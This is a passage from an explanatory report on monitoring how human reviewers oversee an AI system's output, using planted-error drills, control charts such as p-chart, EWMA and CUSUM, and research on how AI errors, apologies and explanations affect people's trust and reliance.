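A better approach may be short bursts of practice in which half the items contain a target and people get feedback on every answer. Chen and Howe review one study in which bursts raised both hits and false alarms, and two in which they also improved sensitivity, one with laboratory staff who screen for cervical cancer and one with airport screeners. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that screeners' improvement persisted when threats became rare again, but Chen and Howe warn that the effect wears off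 within a few dozen items, which is less than a day's work for a reviewer with 50 invoices. A short practice batch each morning would be more realistic than making half of the accounts department's 10,000 monthly proposals wrong, which would mean planting 4,500 errors in a month when the system made 500 of its own.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic's study of Claude Code's permission prompts was a large planted-error test of people working with AI. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one dangerous command, and 13.6% blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The prevalence effect may help explain the drop, since testers who have approved 50 harmless commands have reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, but boredom could also cause it.

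The study measured the group's catch rate precisely, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%, but it revealed almost nothing about any individual. It also avoided the main danger of a live drill by changing only the text of the prompt, so nothing dangerous ran when a tester approved it.

The 13.6% figure is good evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command during routine work, but it is a weak guide to how often professional programmers do so on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not for which behaviour, and this may have made them more careful than usual. The practice environment may have made them less careful.

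Anthropic used the study to support its decision to replace the prompts with an automated check. The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that the check allowed. This comparison is incomplete because even a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones, and Anthropic doesn't report how often either the testers or the check blocked harmless commands in the study.

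### Counting false alarms as well as catches

A reviewer who rejects everything would also get a perfect score on planted errors. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) argue in their framework for testing how well people work with AI, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, that such tests must also measure whether people leave correct output alone. The accounts department can calculate its false-override rate from the spot checks of overridden invoices, after removing the planted ones.

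Over-correction could cancel the benefit of a drill. In the drifted month, the system was wrong on 1,000 invoices and right on 9,000. Suppose drills raised the catch rate from 30% to 60%, but also raised the false-override rate from 1% to 5%. Reviewers would catch 300 more errors and needlessly override 360 more correct outputs. If every needless override put an invoice in the wrong account, the department would end the month with 60 more invoices in the wrong account. That might still be worthwhile if the errors caught were much more costly than the ones introduced, but a team that looked only at planted errors would see the higher catch rate and miss the additional false overrides.

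In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve experts scored teaching videos and then reviewed an AI's scores for the same videos. Their instructions warned that the AI could be wrong. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts caught 44% of these planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct scores.

The experts' catch rate also rose with the size of the error, from 29% for the smallest to 41% and then 55% for the largest. An accounts team that planted larger errors in June than in January would therefore see its catch rate rise even if its reviewers had not improved. It should keep the mix of easy and hard errors roughly constant from month to month.

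### Keeping the test safe, fair and realistic

Planted errors in live work can cause the harm they are supposed to prevent. At a catch rate of 30%, reviewers would accept about 70 of the department's 100 planted errors, and each of those would put a real invoice in the wrong account. The software should therefore hold every planted invoice and restore the right account before it reaches the ledger. Where the software can't do this reliably, a practice batch is safer, although reviewers will probably be more careful with one. The team also has to keep planted errors out of its ordinary figures, because 30 caught errors would raise the monthly count of overrides from 390 to 420, a bigger change than the drift produced.

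Staff may resent the tests. Hunter and colleagues worry about a workplace where employees are anxious because someone may trick them at any moment. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their TIP results. The department can tell reviewers that it plants errors, and why, without revealing when. The airport's screeners also knew about TIP. Knowing this may make reviewers more careful, but as long as they can't tell planted errors from real ones, they have to be equally careful with both. Scoring only the group should remove much of the anxiety and lose little information, because individual scores would be mostly noise.

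Unrealistic planted errors are a problem even at airports, which create them with specialised threat image projection (TIP) software. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 TIP images. The ratings implied that 34% of such images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The researchers argue that TIP still serves its purpose because two-thirds of the images looked realistic, but they warn that screeners might learn to look for the flaws instead of the threats.

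An accounts team can avoid most of this by reusing errors its system has made, on similar invoices. It should include both errors that reviewers overrode and errors they missed that a spot check later found, because the first are easier than average to catch and the second are harder. In the drifted month, reviewers caught 300 errors and missed 700, so a realistic set would contain about three caught errors for every seven missed ones. A second person should confirm that each planted error is really wrong. Dong and colleagues had to discard 8 of their 34 planted errors because the experts had no clear consensus on the right score or spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video.

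Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors. At the airport, average hit rates rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from greater skill and how much from familiarity with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images every year, and Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more, especially the easy ones, when the average hit rate approaches 90%. Peh and colleagues make the same point about exams, where a question that circulates among candidates "no longer measures what it did". In an office, one reviewer may tell the others which invoice was fake, so each planted error is best used once. The number planted each week should also vary at random, because reviewers who know how many to expect may relax once they have found them.

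The department can test for both problems by comparing the catch rate for planted errors with the catch rate estimated from spot checks. In the drifted month, the spot checks put the catch rate between 22% and 39%. If reviewers caught 70% of the planted errors in the same month, those errors were either easier than real ones or recognisable as fakes. Airports can similarly compare TIP results with those of covert tests, which Buser and colleagues think should continue alongside TIP.

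## Deciding when a change in the numbers is an alarm

The accounts department now has three figures to follow each month: the override rate, the share of accepted invoices that a spot check finds wrong, and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. All three vary by chance even when nothing has changed. A manager who investigates every movement will waste time on random variation, but may miss a slow decline by waiting for an obvious change.

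A control chart plots a figure over time, with two limits that mark how far chance alone would normally move it. The method comes from manufacturing and is well known in medicine, but many hospitals don't use it. *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* (Neuburger, Walker and colleagues, 2017) cites a review of 1,488 charts used by 30 English hospital boards. Only 6% of those charts included limits to show the role of chance.

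### Limits for the override rate

The simplest control chart for a proportion is the p-chart. If p is the usual rate and n is the number of cases in each period, the limits are

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical size of a chance movement. With 10,000 invoices a month and a usual override rate of 3.95%, the standard error is about 0.19 percentage points. The limits are therefore 3.37% and 4.53%, or 337 and 453 overrides. If nothing changed, about one month in 370 would fall outside them.

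This chart would signal in the earlier example where the system got worse (690 overrides) and in the one where reviewers' attention faded (245 overrides). It would not signal in the drifted month, when both happened and reviewers overrode 390 invoices. No choice of limits can fix this, because the override rate hardly changed.

The chart can also signal when neither the system nor the reviewers have changed. In the earlier example where invoices from new suppliers rose from 2,000 to 3,000, overrides rose to 493, well above the upper limit. The formula assumes that every invoice has the same chance of an override, but in real work that chance varies with the season, the suppliers and who is on holiday. If ordinary months keep falling outside the limits, the team should set wider ones based on how much overrides have varied in past months.

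Teams can add rules to detect smaller changes that persist. Neuburger and colleagues also treat it as a signal when two of three consecutive points lie more than two standard errors from the usual rate on the same side, or when eight in a row are all above or all below it. With each extra rule, teams detect some changes sooner but also get some more false alarms.

### Averages for slow change

A p-chart judges each period mostly by itself, so it is slow to reveal a gradual decline. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) carries the past forward, giving most weight to the latest figure and steadily less to older ones. For weekly override rates, the team might use

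new average = 0.2 × this week's rate + 0.8 × last week's average

The average varies less than the weekly rate, so its limits can be tighter. For a weight of λ, their width settles at √(λ/(2 − λ)) times that of the ordinary limits, which is one-third when λ is 0.2. With 2,500 invoices a week, the ordinary limits are 2.78% and 5.12%, and those for the average are 3.56% and 4.34%.

Suppose the catch rate falls from 60% by two percentage points a week while the system stays 95% reliable. The override rate then falls by 0.1 percentage points a week. Leaving chance aside, the weekly rate would cross its lower limit in week 12, when the catch rate was 36%, while the average would cross its limit in week 8, when the catch rate was 44%. A smaller weight makes the average smoother but slower to return to normal after the team fixes a problem.

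### A running score for planted errors

A team can update a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart after every planted error instead of waiting for the end of the week. It first chooses two catch rates: the usual one, here 60%, and a lower one it would want to detect, here 30%. Each result is then evidence for one rate or the other.

A miss has a probability of 0.7 if the catch rate is 30% and 0.4 if it is 60%, so each miss adds ln(0.7/0.4) = 0.56 to the score. A catch has probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, so each catch adds ln(0.3/0.6) = −0.69. The score never goes below zero, because otherwise a long run of good results could hide a later decline. The team raises an alarm when the score reaches 3. At that point, the results since the score last left zero are about 20 times more likely under a 30% catch rate than under the usual 60% (e³ ≈ 20).

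Here is a short sequence:

| Planted error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | catch | miss | miss | catch | miss | miss | miss | catch | miss | miss | miss |
| Score | 0 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.55 | 2.10 | 1.41 | 1.97 | 2.53 | 3.09 |

The first catch would take the score to −0.69, so it stays at zero. The alarm comes at the eleventh planted error, after eight misses and three catches. Six misses in a row would also have triggered the alarm.

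A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. The figures below are approximations that assume the score starts at zero, all planted errors are equally hard to catch, and the results are independent.

| Alarm threshold | Average number of planted errors before an alarm if the catch rate has fallen to 30% | Average number of planted errors before a false alarm if it is still 60% |
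|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 14 | about 160 |
| 4 | about 19 | about 480 |
| 5 | about 25 | about 1,300 |

The department plants 100 errors a month, or five per working day. With a threshold of 3, it would detect the fall in about three working days but would have a false alarm roughly every month and a half. With a threshold of 5, detection would take about five days and false alarms would come about once a year. The higher threshold is clearly better here, since two extra days of delay do little harm. A team that plants only ten errors a month might prefer 3, because it would need about six weeks to detect the same fall at that threshold and two and a half months at 5.

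Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, faced the same choice when monitoring how many newborns in a maternity unit were in poor condition five minutes after birth. For first-time mothers, raising the threshold from 1.0 to 1.5 would have lengthened the average time between false alarms from 1,730 deliveries to 4,420, but it would also have lengthened the average delay in detecting a real deterioration from 710 deliveries to 1,300. They chose the lower threshold because the outcome was rare and they did not want to miss a return to the unit's earlier, worse rate.

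These averages can mislead because the number of planted errors before an alarm varies greatly, and more than half of false alarms come sooner than the average, as Neuburger and colleagues note. At a threshold of 3, about half would come within the first 110 planted errors. The team's estimate of its usual catch rate may also be off, since 100 planted errors give the rate only to within about ten percentage points. If the true rate were 55% instead of 60%, false alarms at a threshold of 3 would come about every 85 planted errors. Smaller declines take longer to detect. If the catch rate fell only to 45%, the alarm would take about 33 planted errors on average.

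Neuburger and colleagues compared methods set to have similar false-alarm rates and found that the CUSUM was the fastest. When the rate of an adverse event rose from 10% to 20%, the CUSUM signalled after 70 patients on average, the EWMA after 170 and the p-chart after 200. But a CUSUM score is hard to interpret. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* preferred the EWMA for feedback to doctors, partly because it was easier to read. The department could use the CUSUM to raise alarms but show reviewers the plain catch rate.

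### Control charts on AI in hospitals

Hospitals have begun to use these charts to monitor AI and the people who work with it, but the practice is new. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

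The closest example to reliance drift is in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026). At each of two British hospital trusts, four readers reviewed 180 archived chest X-rays in ten sessions over three months, accepting or rejecting an AI's findings. Agreement with the AI stayed about level at one trust and rose significantly at the other, from roughly 70% to 82% according to the fitted model.

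The researchers also kept a CUSUM chart for each reader, and none crossed its limits. One of the four readers at the second trust agreed with the AI more over time, while another agreed less. Each of the four made 180 decisions, which was probably too few to establish a change on an individual chart, but their combined data were enough to show a trend.

Luis and colleagues had no independent right answers, so they could not tell whether agreement rose because readers had learned when to rely on the AI or because they had stopped checking it. Readers at the second trust were less experienced and fitted the reviews around their clinical duties, which may explain part of the difference between the trusts.

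Charts can be more informative when they track the size of people's corrections. In *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*, van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues (2025) compared organ outlines that AI drew for radiotherapy with the versions that clinicians approved. Over six months, their system flagged 93 of 3,093 outlines for unusually large or small corrections, and 12 of those were human errors. It also flagged 16 sustained shifts and one steady drift. Four of the shifts were in corrections to outlines of the humerus, the upper-arm bone, and followed a software upgrade.

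Clinicians had noticed the problem with the humerus at the same time, so the chart confirmed it but did not give earlier warning. The other 12 shifts were temporary and stayed within the control limits. The study did not measure how many real problems the system missed.

An alarm can have a cause unrelated to reliability or attention, such as a user's mistake or a changed label. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) charts how often radiologists at the Mayo Clinic in the United States accepted, rejected or sent back the output of an algorithm that measures body composition. One week the count rose far above its limit because a new user, who wanted the results of a different algorithm, had been clicking on these by mistake. The team also found an algorithm whose weekly runs had dropped to zero because scans stopped reaching it after someone changed the description attached to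 them. Both cases support Sibanda and Sibanda's recommendation to check the accuracy of the data before investigating anything else.

### From an alarm to a likely cause

Once the data are confirmed to be correct, the three figures together can usually narrow down the cause. The table uses the running example, in which an ordinary month has a reliability of 95%, a catch rate of 60% and a false-override rate of 1%. The row for needless rejection assumes the false-override rate has risen to 5%.

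| Likely cause | Override rate | Errors among accepted invoices | Planted errors caught | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 4.0% | 2.1% | 60% | None |
| Worse system | 6.9% | 4.3% | 60% | Rerun a fixed set of invoices with known answers |
| Less attentive reviewers | 2.5% | 3.6% | 30% | Look for changes in workload, staffing and review time |
| Both of these | 3.9% | 7.3% | 30% | Have a second person check large invoices before payment |
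| Needless rejection | 7.8% | 2.2% | 60% or more | Check a sample of overrides and show reviewers the results |
| Harder mix of cases | 4.9% | 2.8% | 60% | Recalculate each rate by type of supplier |

The override rate rises above its limit in three of these rows. Planted errors can't distinguish between them, because reviewers still catch as many as before. A spot check of the overrides can identify needless rejection, because only 39% of overrides would be justified in that row, compared with 76% in an ordinary month.

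In the overall numbers, a harder mix of cases looks like a slightly worse system. The team can tell the two apart only by separating regular suppliers from new ones and finding that neither group's rates have changed. The department still has a problem, because its missed errors have risen from 200 to about 266 a month, but complaining to the vendor won't solve it. The department could move some checking time to invoices from new suppliers.

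The spot-check column is less exact than it looks. A sample of 300 accepted invoices would contain about six errors in an ordinary month, and a p-chart would signal at 14. The sample would contain about 22 errors in the drifted month, well above the limit, but only about 11 if attention alone had faded, which would usually not set off an alarm. The planted-error CUSUM would detect fading attention much sooner. The spot-check chart also can't signal an improvement, because its lower limit is zero.

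### What makes alarms unreliable

Small teams have wide limits. If an office handles 300 invoices a month and usually overrides 12 of them, its limits are 0.6% and 7.4%, so overrides could rise to 22 a month without an alarm. Combining several months narrows the limits but delays the alarm. Neuburger and colleagues give the example of an operation for cancer of the gullet or stomach that a typical English hospital performs 25 to 30 times a year. A p-chart with few false alarms would need to combine several years of these operations for each point. A chart that updates with each case suits small teams better.

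If budget holders take up to three months to report a wrong account, the latest months can seem to have fewer errors than they did. The team should plot each error in the month when the reviewer accepted it, and treat recent months as provisional. It should also keep the raw records long enough to cover this delay. Luis and colleagues lost part of one trust's monitoring data because the platform deleted it after 30 days.

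Some outcomes remain misleading however long a team waits. If an AI correctly predicts that a patient will become ill, and the prediction prompts treatment that prevents the illness, the prediction looks wrong. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* considers withholding the AI's output for randomly chosen patients to get a fair measurement, but warns that this could put those patients at risk once clinicians depend on the tool.

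Watching many subgroups at once produces more false alarms. Suppose the department kept a separate monthly chart for each of its ten reviewers on each of five kinds of invoice. With limits at three standard errors, those 50 charts would together produce a false alarm about every seven months. With limits at two standard errors, they would produce more than two false alarms a month. Widening the limits to about four standard errors would reduce the combined rate to about that of a single chart with limits at three, but would make real changes harder to detect.

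The trial in the two British trusts had this weakness. Luis and colleagues kept separate charts for many X-ray findings, for two AI products and for shifts in two directions, and set each chart to have about a 5% chance of a false alarm. Four charts signalled a shift in an AI's output, and the researchers accept that some of those signals may be due to chance. A team can reduce the problem by choosing a few important groups in advance and using other breakdowns only to find the cause of an alarm.

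#### After a model update

A new version of the system makes the old limits unreliable, because the usual override rate may have changed. Users don't always know when they have a new version. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) treat any vendor update to the underlying model as a new version, even if the product keeps its name. Their rule is for AI judges, which are models that grade the output of other AI systems, but it makes sense for the accounts system too.

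Another suggested check is rescoring a fixed set of labelled cases to find out whether a judge has changed. The department could keep 500 past invoices with settled answers and run them through the system every month and after any announced update. No reviewer takes part, so a change in the results must come from the system or its settings. The set will gradually become less like current work, so it can't replace spot checks.

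The results should be broken down by type of invoice. In the radiotherapy study, the upgrade that led to an increase in unusual corrections of the humerus was followed by a decrease for the heart. An average over all organs could have hidden both changes.

If the new version is acceptable, the team can mark the date on its charts and calculate new limits from the following weeks, doing extra spot checks in the meantime. Van Acht and colleagues also say that limits may need updating after a known shift. They calculated theirs from as few as 11 cases per organ, and limits based on so few cases can easily be too wide or too narrow. Other researchers recommend 300 cases for this kind of chart.

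Resetting the limits can also hide a gradual rise in errors. Suppose each of four updates raises the error rate among accepted invoices by half a percentage point, and the team resets its limits every time. The rate would go from 2% to 4% without an alarm. To prevent this, the department needs a maximum error rate, such as 3%, that stays the same when the limits are reset.

The planted-error chart doesn't need an automatic reset, because it measures the reviewers. But the new version of the AI may make different mistakes. If it does, the team should replace any planted errors that no longer resemble real ones. If the replacements are easier or harder to catch, the team will also need a new usual catch rate.

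### Composite trust scores

Some proposals would replace these separate figures with a single score. *Human-AI Trust Misalignment Detection System* (Bhatnagar, 2026) describes "trust alignment scores" based on how often people accept or override an AI's recommendations, how quickly they respond, and how far their confidence differs from the AI's. Its companion proposal, *AI Autopilot Risk* (Bhatnagar, 2026), combines response time, time spent on the page, acceptance patterns and engagement into an "Autopilot Risk Score". When the score is high, the software would intervene to restore the person's attention.

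Neither abstract reports testing whether people with worse scores miss more errors. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) is more cautious about a related idea, that data on people's working environment can predict when they will review less well. It calls this "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result".

There is reason to doubt untested scores that combine review time with acceptance rate. Short review times and high acceptance rates are each ambiguous, and combining them keeps the ambiguity while hiding which one changed. A score could also improve while the catch rate fell, for instance if tired reviewers took longer over each invoice.

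A vendor could test the score directly by calculating it for many reviewers and checking whether it predicts the share of planted errors they catch the following month. If it did, the score would be useful as a low-effort warning between tests. The accounts department couldn't do this alone, since it has only ten reviewers and would need to give each one hundreds of planted errors to rank them reliably.

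## How an error changes trust, and what apologies and explanations restore

A reviewer who sees one glaring mistake may start to distrust a system well before any control chart signals a change. Whether this is an overreaction depends on how much a single error should lower the reviewer's trust.

### How far one error should lower an estimate

A Beta distribution is a standard way to describe a belief about a success rate. In Beta(a, b), a stands for the successes seen so far and b for the failures, and the estimated reliability is a/(a + b). Suppose a reviewer knows that 95 of the last 100 checked invoices were right and 5 were wrong. The belief is Beta(95, 5) and the estimate is 95%. One more failure makes it Beta(95, 6):

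95 / (95 + 6) = 94.1%

So the error should lower the estimate by about one percentage point. After 9,500 successes and 500 failures, the drop should be less than a hundredth of a point. After only 19 successes and one failure, the estimate would fall from 95% to 90.5%. An early error should therefore lower the estimate more when it happens, but the order of the results shouldn't affect the final estimate.

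This calculation assumes that every invoice is equally likely to be wrong and that the system hasn't changed. An error justifies a larger revision if it casts doubt on either assumption.

A single error, once explained, may reveal a whole class of failures. Suppose the system records a credit note, which a supplier issues to give money back, as a charge, and a colleague discovers that the system ignores minus signs. One example is then enough to conclude that the system gets nearly all credit notes wrong. If credit notes account for 200 of the month's 10,000 documents and 200 of the usual 500 errors, the other 9,800 documents contain only 300 errors, so the estimate of the system's accuracy on them should rise from 95% to about 97%.

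The error may also be a sign that the system has changed. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that an update has broken the system, leaving it right only half the time. A broken version makes errors ten times as often as a normal one (50% versus 5%). One error therefore raises the chance that the system is broken from 1% to 9%, two in a row raise it to 50%, and three raise it to 91%. It is reasonable for the reviewer to stop trusting the system after three straight errors.

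### Why people abandon a better algorithm

The idea of algorithm aversion comes from five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, with 2,367 people in all. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Before the main task, some participants saw 15 of the model's predictions beside the true results, some saw how their own predictions turned out, some saw both and some saw neither. They all then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students.

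People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it would have earned them an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. Across the five studies, the 741 people who saw both the model's results and human results were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had seen it do better. The aversion also appeared in a task where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

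Participants were reasonable to lose some confidence in the model, because its predictions in the first study missed by more than 20 percentile points on average and they had known little about it except that "thoughtful analysts" had built it. Their choice of forecast is harder to defend, because most people who had seen the model perform still bet on the human, even though they were about equally confident in both. Asking them how confident they were would not have revealed how little they would rely on the model.

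*Algorithm aversion* also applies to a narrower situation than its title suggests. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, report that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. The two findings are compatible, because those of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who had not seen the model err also had more confidence in it than in human forecasts. The bonus choice was also all or nothing, whereas an accounts reviewer can accept the AI's output on one invoice and override it on the next.

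People may override an algorithm for reasons unrelated to its errors. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) shows mathematically that a worker concerned about reputation can rationally override a more accurate algorithm. This can't explain the bonus experiments, where the choice affected only the participant's own pay. But a clerk who accepts everything the system suggests may worry about looking dispensable, and an apology from the system wouldn't change that.

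### How fast trust falls and returns

More recent experiments do not always find that people overreact to an AI's errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents whenever it succeeded.

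The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who was indifferent to risk and expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen would have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants therefore undervalued the tool most after only one error, and their bids fell by 6 cents between one error and five, instead of 20. Part of the shortfall may be because participants doubted themselves, as they had to write their own instructions to the tool.

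Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to deter people more than failures on hard ones, but found no significant difference in bids. Failures on easy diagrams did lower people's stated expectations of AI more, so a survey alone would have suggested an effect that barely showed in what people were willing to pay.

A run of errors can do lasting damage to trust. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a stated level of confidence. Participants bet up to 10 cents on whether each answer was right and then saw the result. For one group, the AI gave five wrong answers with high confidence after the tenth question, then returned to normal for the remaining 45.

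The group that saw the bad run bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that never saw it. They also judged the AI correctly less often (78% against 89%) and earned less per question afterwards (4.0 cents against 5.2). A single confident error had no statistically clear effect on bets, but three did.

The initial loss of trust was justified. The AI was normally right 70% of the time, so five errors in a row would occur by chance only about once in 400 runs, and it had never been so confident when wrong. The slow recovery is more of a problem. In a further comparison, people who had seen five confident errors became better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, with their accuracy rising from 86% up to question 40 to 90% after it. But they still bet cautiously, at 5.4 cents before that point and 5.3 cents after. However, the experiment took under seven minutes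 on average, and Dhuliawala and colleagues think that longer gaps between uses might weaken this distrust.

Other results are mixed. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that people's trust in a decision aid generally rose as they saw how accurate it was, but dropped right after the AI made one of their answers worse. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) looked at cases where an AI contradicted a participant's strongly held view and the participant barely changed their estimate, which suggests that the AI's mistake seemed obvious. On the next task, participants changed their estimates in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. Adjusting for differences between people and tasks shrank the gap to 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the apparent reaction to a mistake may come from people who ignore most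 advice.

#### First failures and later ones

In several robot experiments, trust falls most after the first failure. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved six puzzles with a robot that failed during the second, fourth and sixth. Trust averaged 6.66 on a seven-point scale after the flawless first puzzle, fell to 5.69 after the first failure, and then changed little.

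*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* seems to contradict the results of Tabatabaei and colleagues. In this 2025 study, trust was 65.3 at the start, and it fell by 19.5 points at the first failure and by 20.1 at the second. But a success between the two failures had brought trust back up to 74.2, so it had further to fall again. Tabatabaei and colleagues asked for ratings only after the first puzzle and after each failure, and would have missed any such recovery. Within each experiment, trust was similar immediately after every failure, at 57.0 and 54.1 in the 2025 study and around 5.7 in Tabatabaei and colleagues' study.

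People may also get used to errors. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), trust in a bathing robot dropped when it began to make mistakes, then returned almost to its starting level even though the robot kept making them.

Comparing first and later failures doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because a later failure also follows an earlier one. Practice with the system also affects trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study of logistics professionals who came to trust an imperfect AI planning system more over time, as they learned to anticipate and adjust its suggestions.

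### Distrust of tasks the system still does well

Experiments suggest that a failure on credit notes could wrongly lead reviewers to reject telephone bills too. In another version of Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game, the AI answered trivia and mathematics questions and made confident errors on only one kind. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind and by 0.53 cents on the other. Participants did distinguish between the two, but more than half of the loss carried over to the kind where nothing had gone wrong.

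*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) suggests a reason. People expected an AI's different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. That assumption is more reasonable for a human colleague, whose carelessness on credit notes might well extend to other work. It can also be right for an AI, for example if a damaged scan reader affects every document. The department would need to check a sample of telephone bills to find out whether the AI makes errors on those too.

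If distrust spreads without cause and reviewers override an extra 2% of correct outputs, they will undo 190 assignments a month, nearly as many as the 200 credit notes the system got wrong.

### Four messages after a failed delivery

Trust repair is anything said or done after an error to restore trust. Researchers have mostly compared four verbal forms: apologies, explanations, promises and denials. Most of these experiments ask people to rate a robot they have just watched fail. The ratings measure trust rather than reliance, and the findings may not apply to decision aids, whose errors can be harder to notice than a robot dropping a puzzle piece. An invoice in the wrong account, for example, looks just like one in the right account.

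*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring reliance. In 60 rounds of a simulated hospital task, participants either sent a robot to deliver medicine by itself or steered it by hand. The robot succeeded on 75% of its solo deliveries and gave one of several messages after each failure. From the choices of 16 people, the researchers estimated whether each person's trust was high or low and how each event changed it.

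| After the delivery | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 100% | 21% |
| Robot fails and denies responsibility | 88% | 0% |
| Robot fails and explains briefly | 83% | 0% |
| Robot fails and explains at length | 74% | 10% |
| Robot fails, apologises and promises to improve | 67% | 4% |

In these estimates, participants sent the robot alone on every simple delivery and 91% of complex ones when their trust was high, but only about half the time when it was low.

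One success was about twice as likely to restore trust as the best message. The differences between messages are much less certain. Even if all 16 people had sent the robot every time, each type of message would have followed only about 60 failures on average, so the gap between 10% and 4% could easily be due to chance.

### Apologies

An apology acknowledges harm, accepts responsibility and implies that whoever caused the harm will try not to repeat it. People respond to apologies from other people, and they may respond to apologies from machines out of habit. In the 2025 study of robot expressions, a sad face and an apology raised trust from 57.0 to 65.6, recovering 44% of the trust lost after the first failure. After the second failure, they recovered 38%. These before-and-after figures don't show how much trust would have returned without an apology.

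Earlier robot experiments conflict on whether apologies repair trust. In *Having The Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert (2022) counted three in which they did and three in which they did not. The cause of the failure may explain some of the disagreement. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that found an apology could help when people blamed the robot's error on a lack of competence.

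*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) tested which kinds of apology people prefer from a chatbot. The 162 participants chose between pairs of apologies to a fictional user. Rote apologies contained only "I'm sorry", empathic ones focused on the harm to the user, and explanatory ones gave the cause of the mistake. Participants preferred explanatory apologies overall, and the preference was clear when the chatbot had got a booking time wrong. They preferred empathic apologies when it had suggested careers based on a gender stereotype, and some thought the explanation sounded like an excuse. No type was a clear favourite when it had invented an academic reference.

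The choices are weak evidence about reliance. Every apology came with a successful correction, the fictional user always accepted it, and participants never had to decide whether to believe the chatbot's next answer. Their ratings suggest that the type of mistake would affect that decision, since they were more willing to trust the chatbot again after the wrong booking time than after the invented reference or the stereotype.

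### Explanations

Explaining the cause of a failure can help people work out whether it is likely to recur and which tasks it affects.

Webb and colleagues tested how an explanation affected trust over time in a computer game where 38 people fought fires alongside a robot. Halfway through, the robot declined to help with a fire for 30 seconds. Half the participants read only that it was busy, while the others read that it had to help someone leave the building first. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 at intervals.

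| | Before the refusal | Right after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial drop in trust, but trust recovered almost fully with it and only partly without it. Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to the refusal at first and consider the reason later. An organisation that judged an explanation by people's immediate reactions might wrongly conclude that it had failed.

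The difference was much smaller on a longer trust questionnaire, where scores fell by 6.4 points without the explanation and by 5.8 with it. Only the 6.4-point fall was statistically significant, but the two falls were nearly equal. The game also required participants to use the robot for some fires, so it couldn't show whether they would have chosen to rely on it.

The robot in the game had made no error. It had a good reason to refuse, and its explanation gave that reason. An accounts system that holds back an invoice because the scan is unreadable is in a similar position. But when a system has put an invoice in the wrong account, it has made an error, and explaining the cause doesn't make the output right.

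The clumsy robot in the puzzle experiment did make real mistakes. After each one, it either said nothing, said that something might have gone wrong and apologised for any trouble, or named the mistake, apologised and, where it could, corrected it. When the robot had failed to grip a piece or put it in the wrong place, Tabatabaei and colleagues found that both apologies led to more trust than silence. But naming and correcting the mistake did not lead to significantly more trust than the vague admission. Participants may have valued the acknowledgement more than the information in it. When the robot merely froze for 15 seconds, neither apology made a significant difference to trust.

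### Promises

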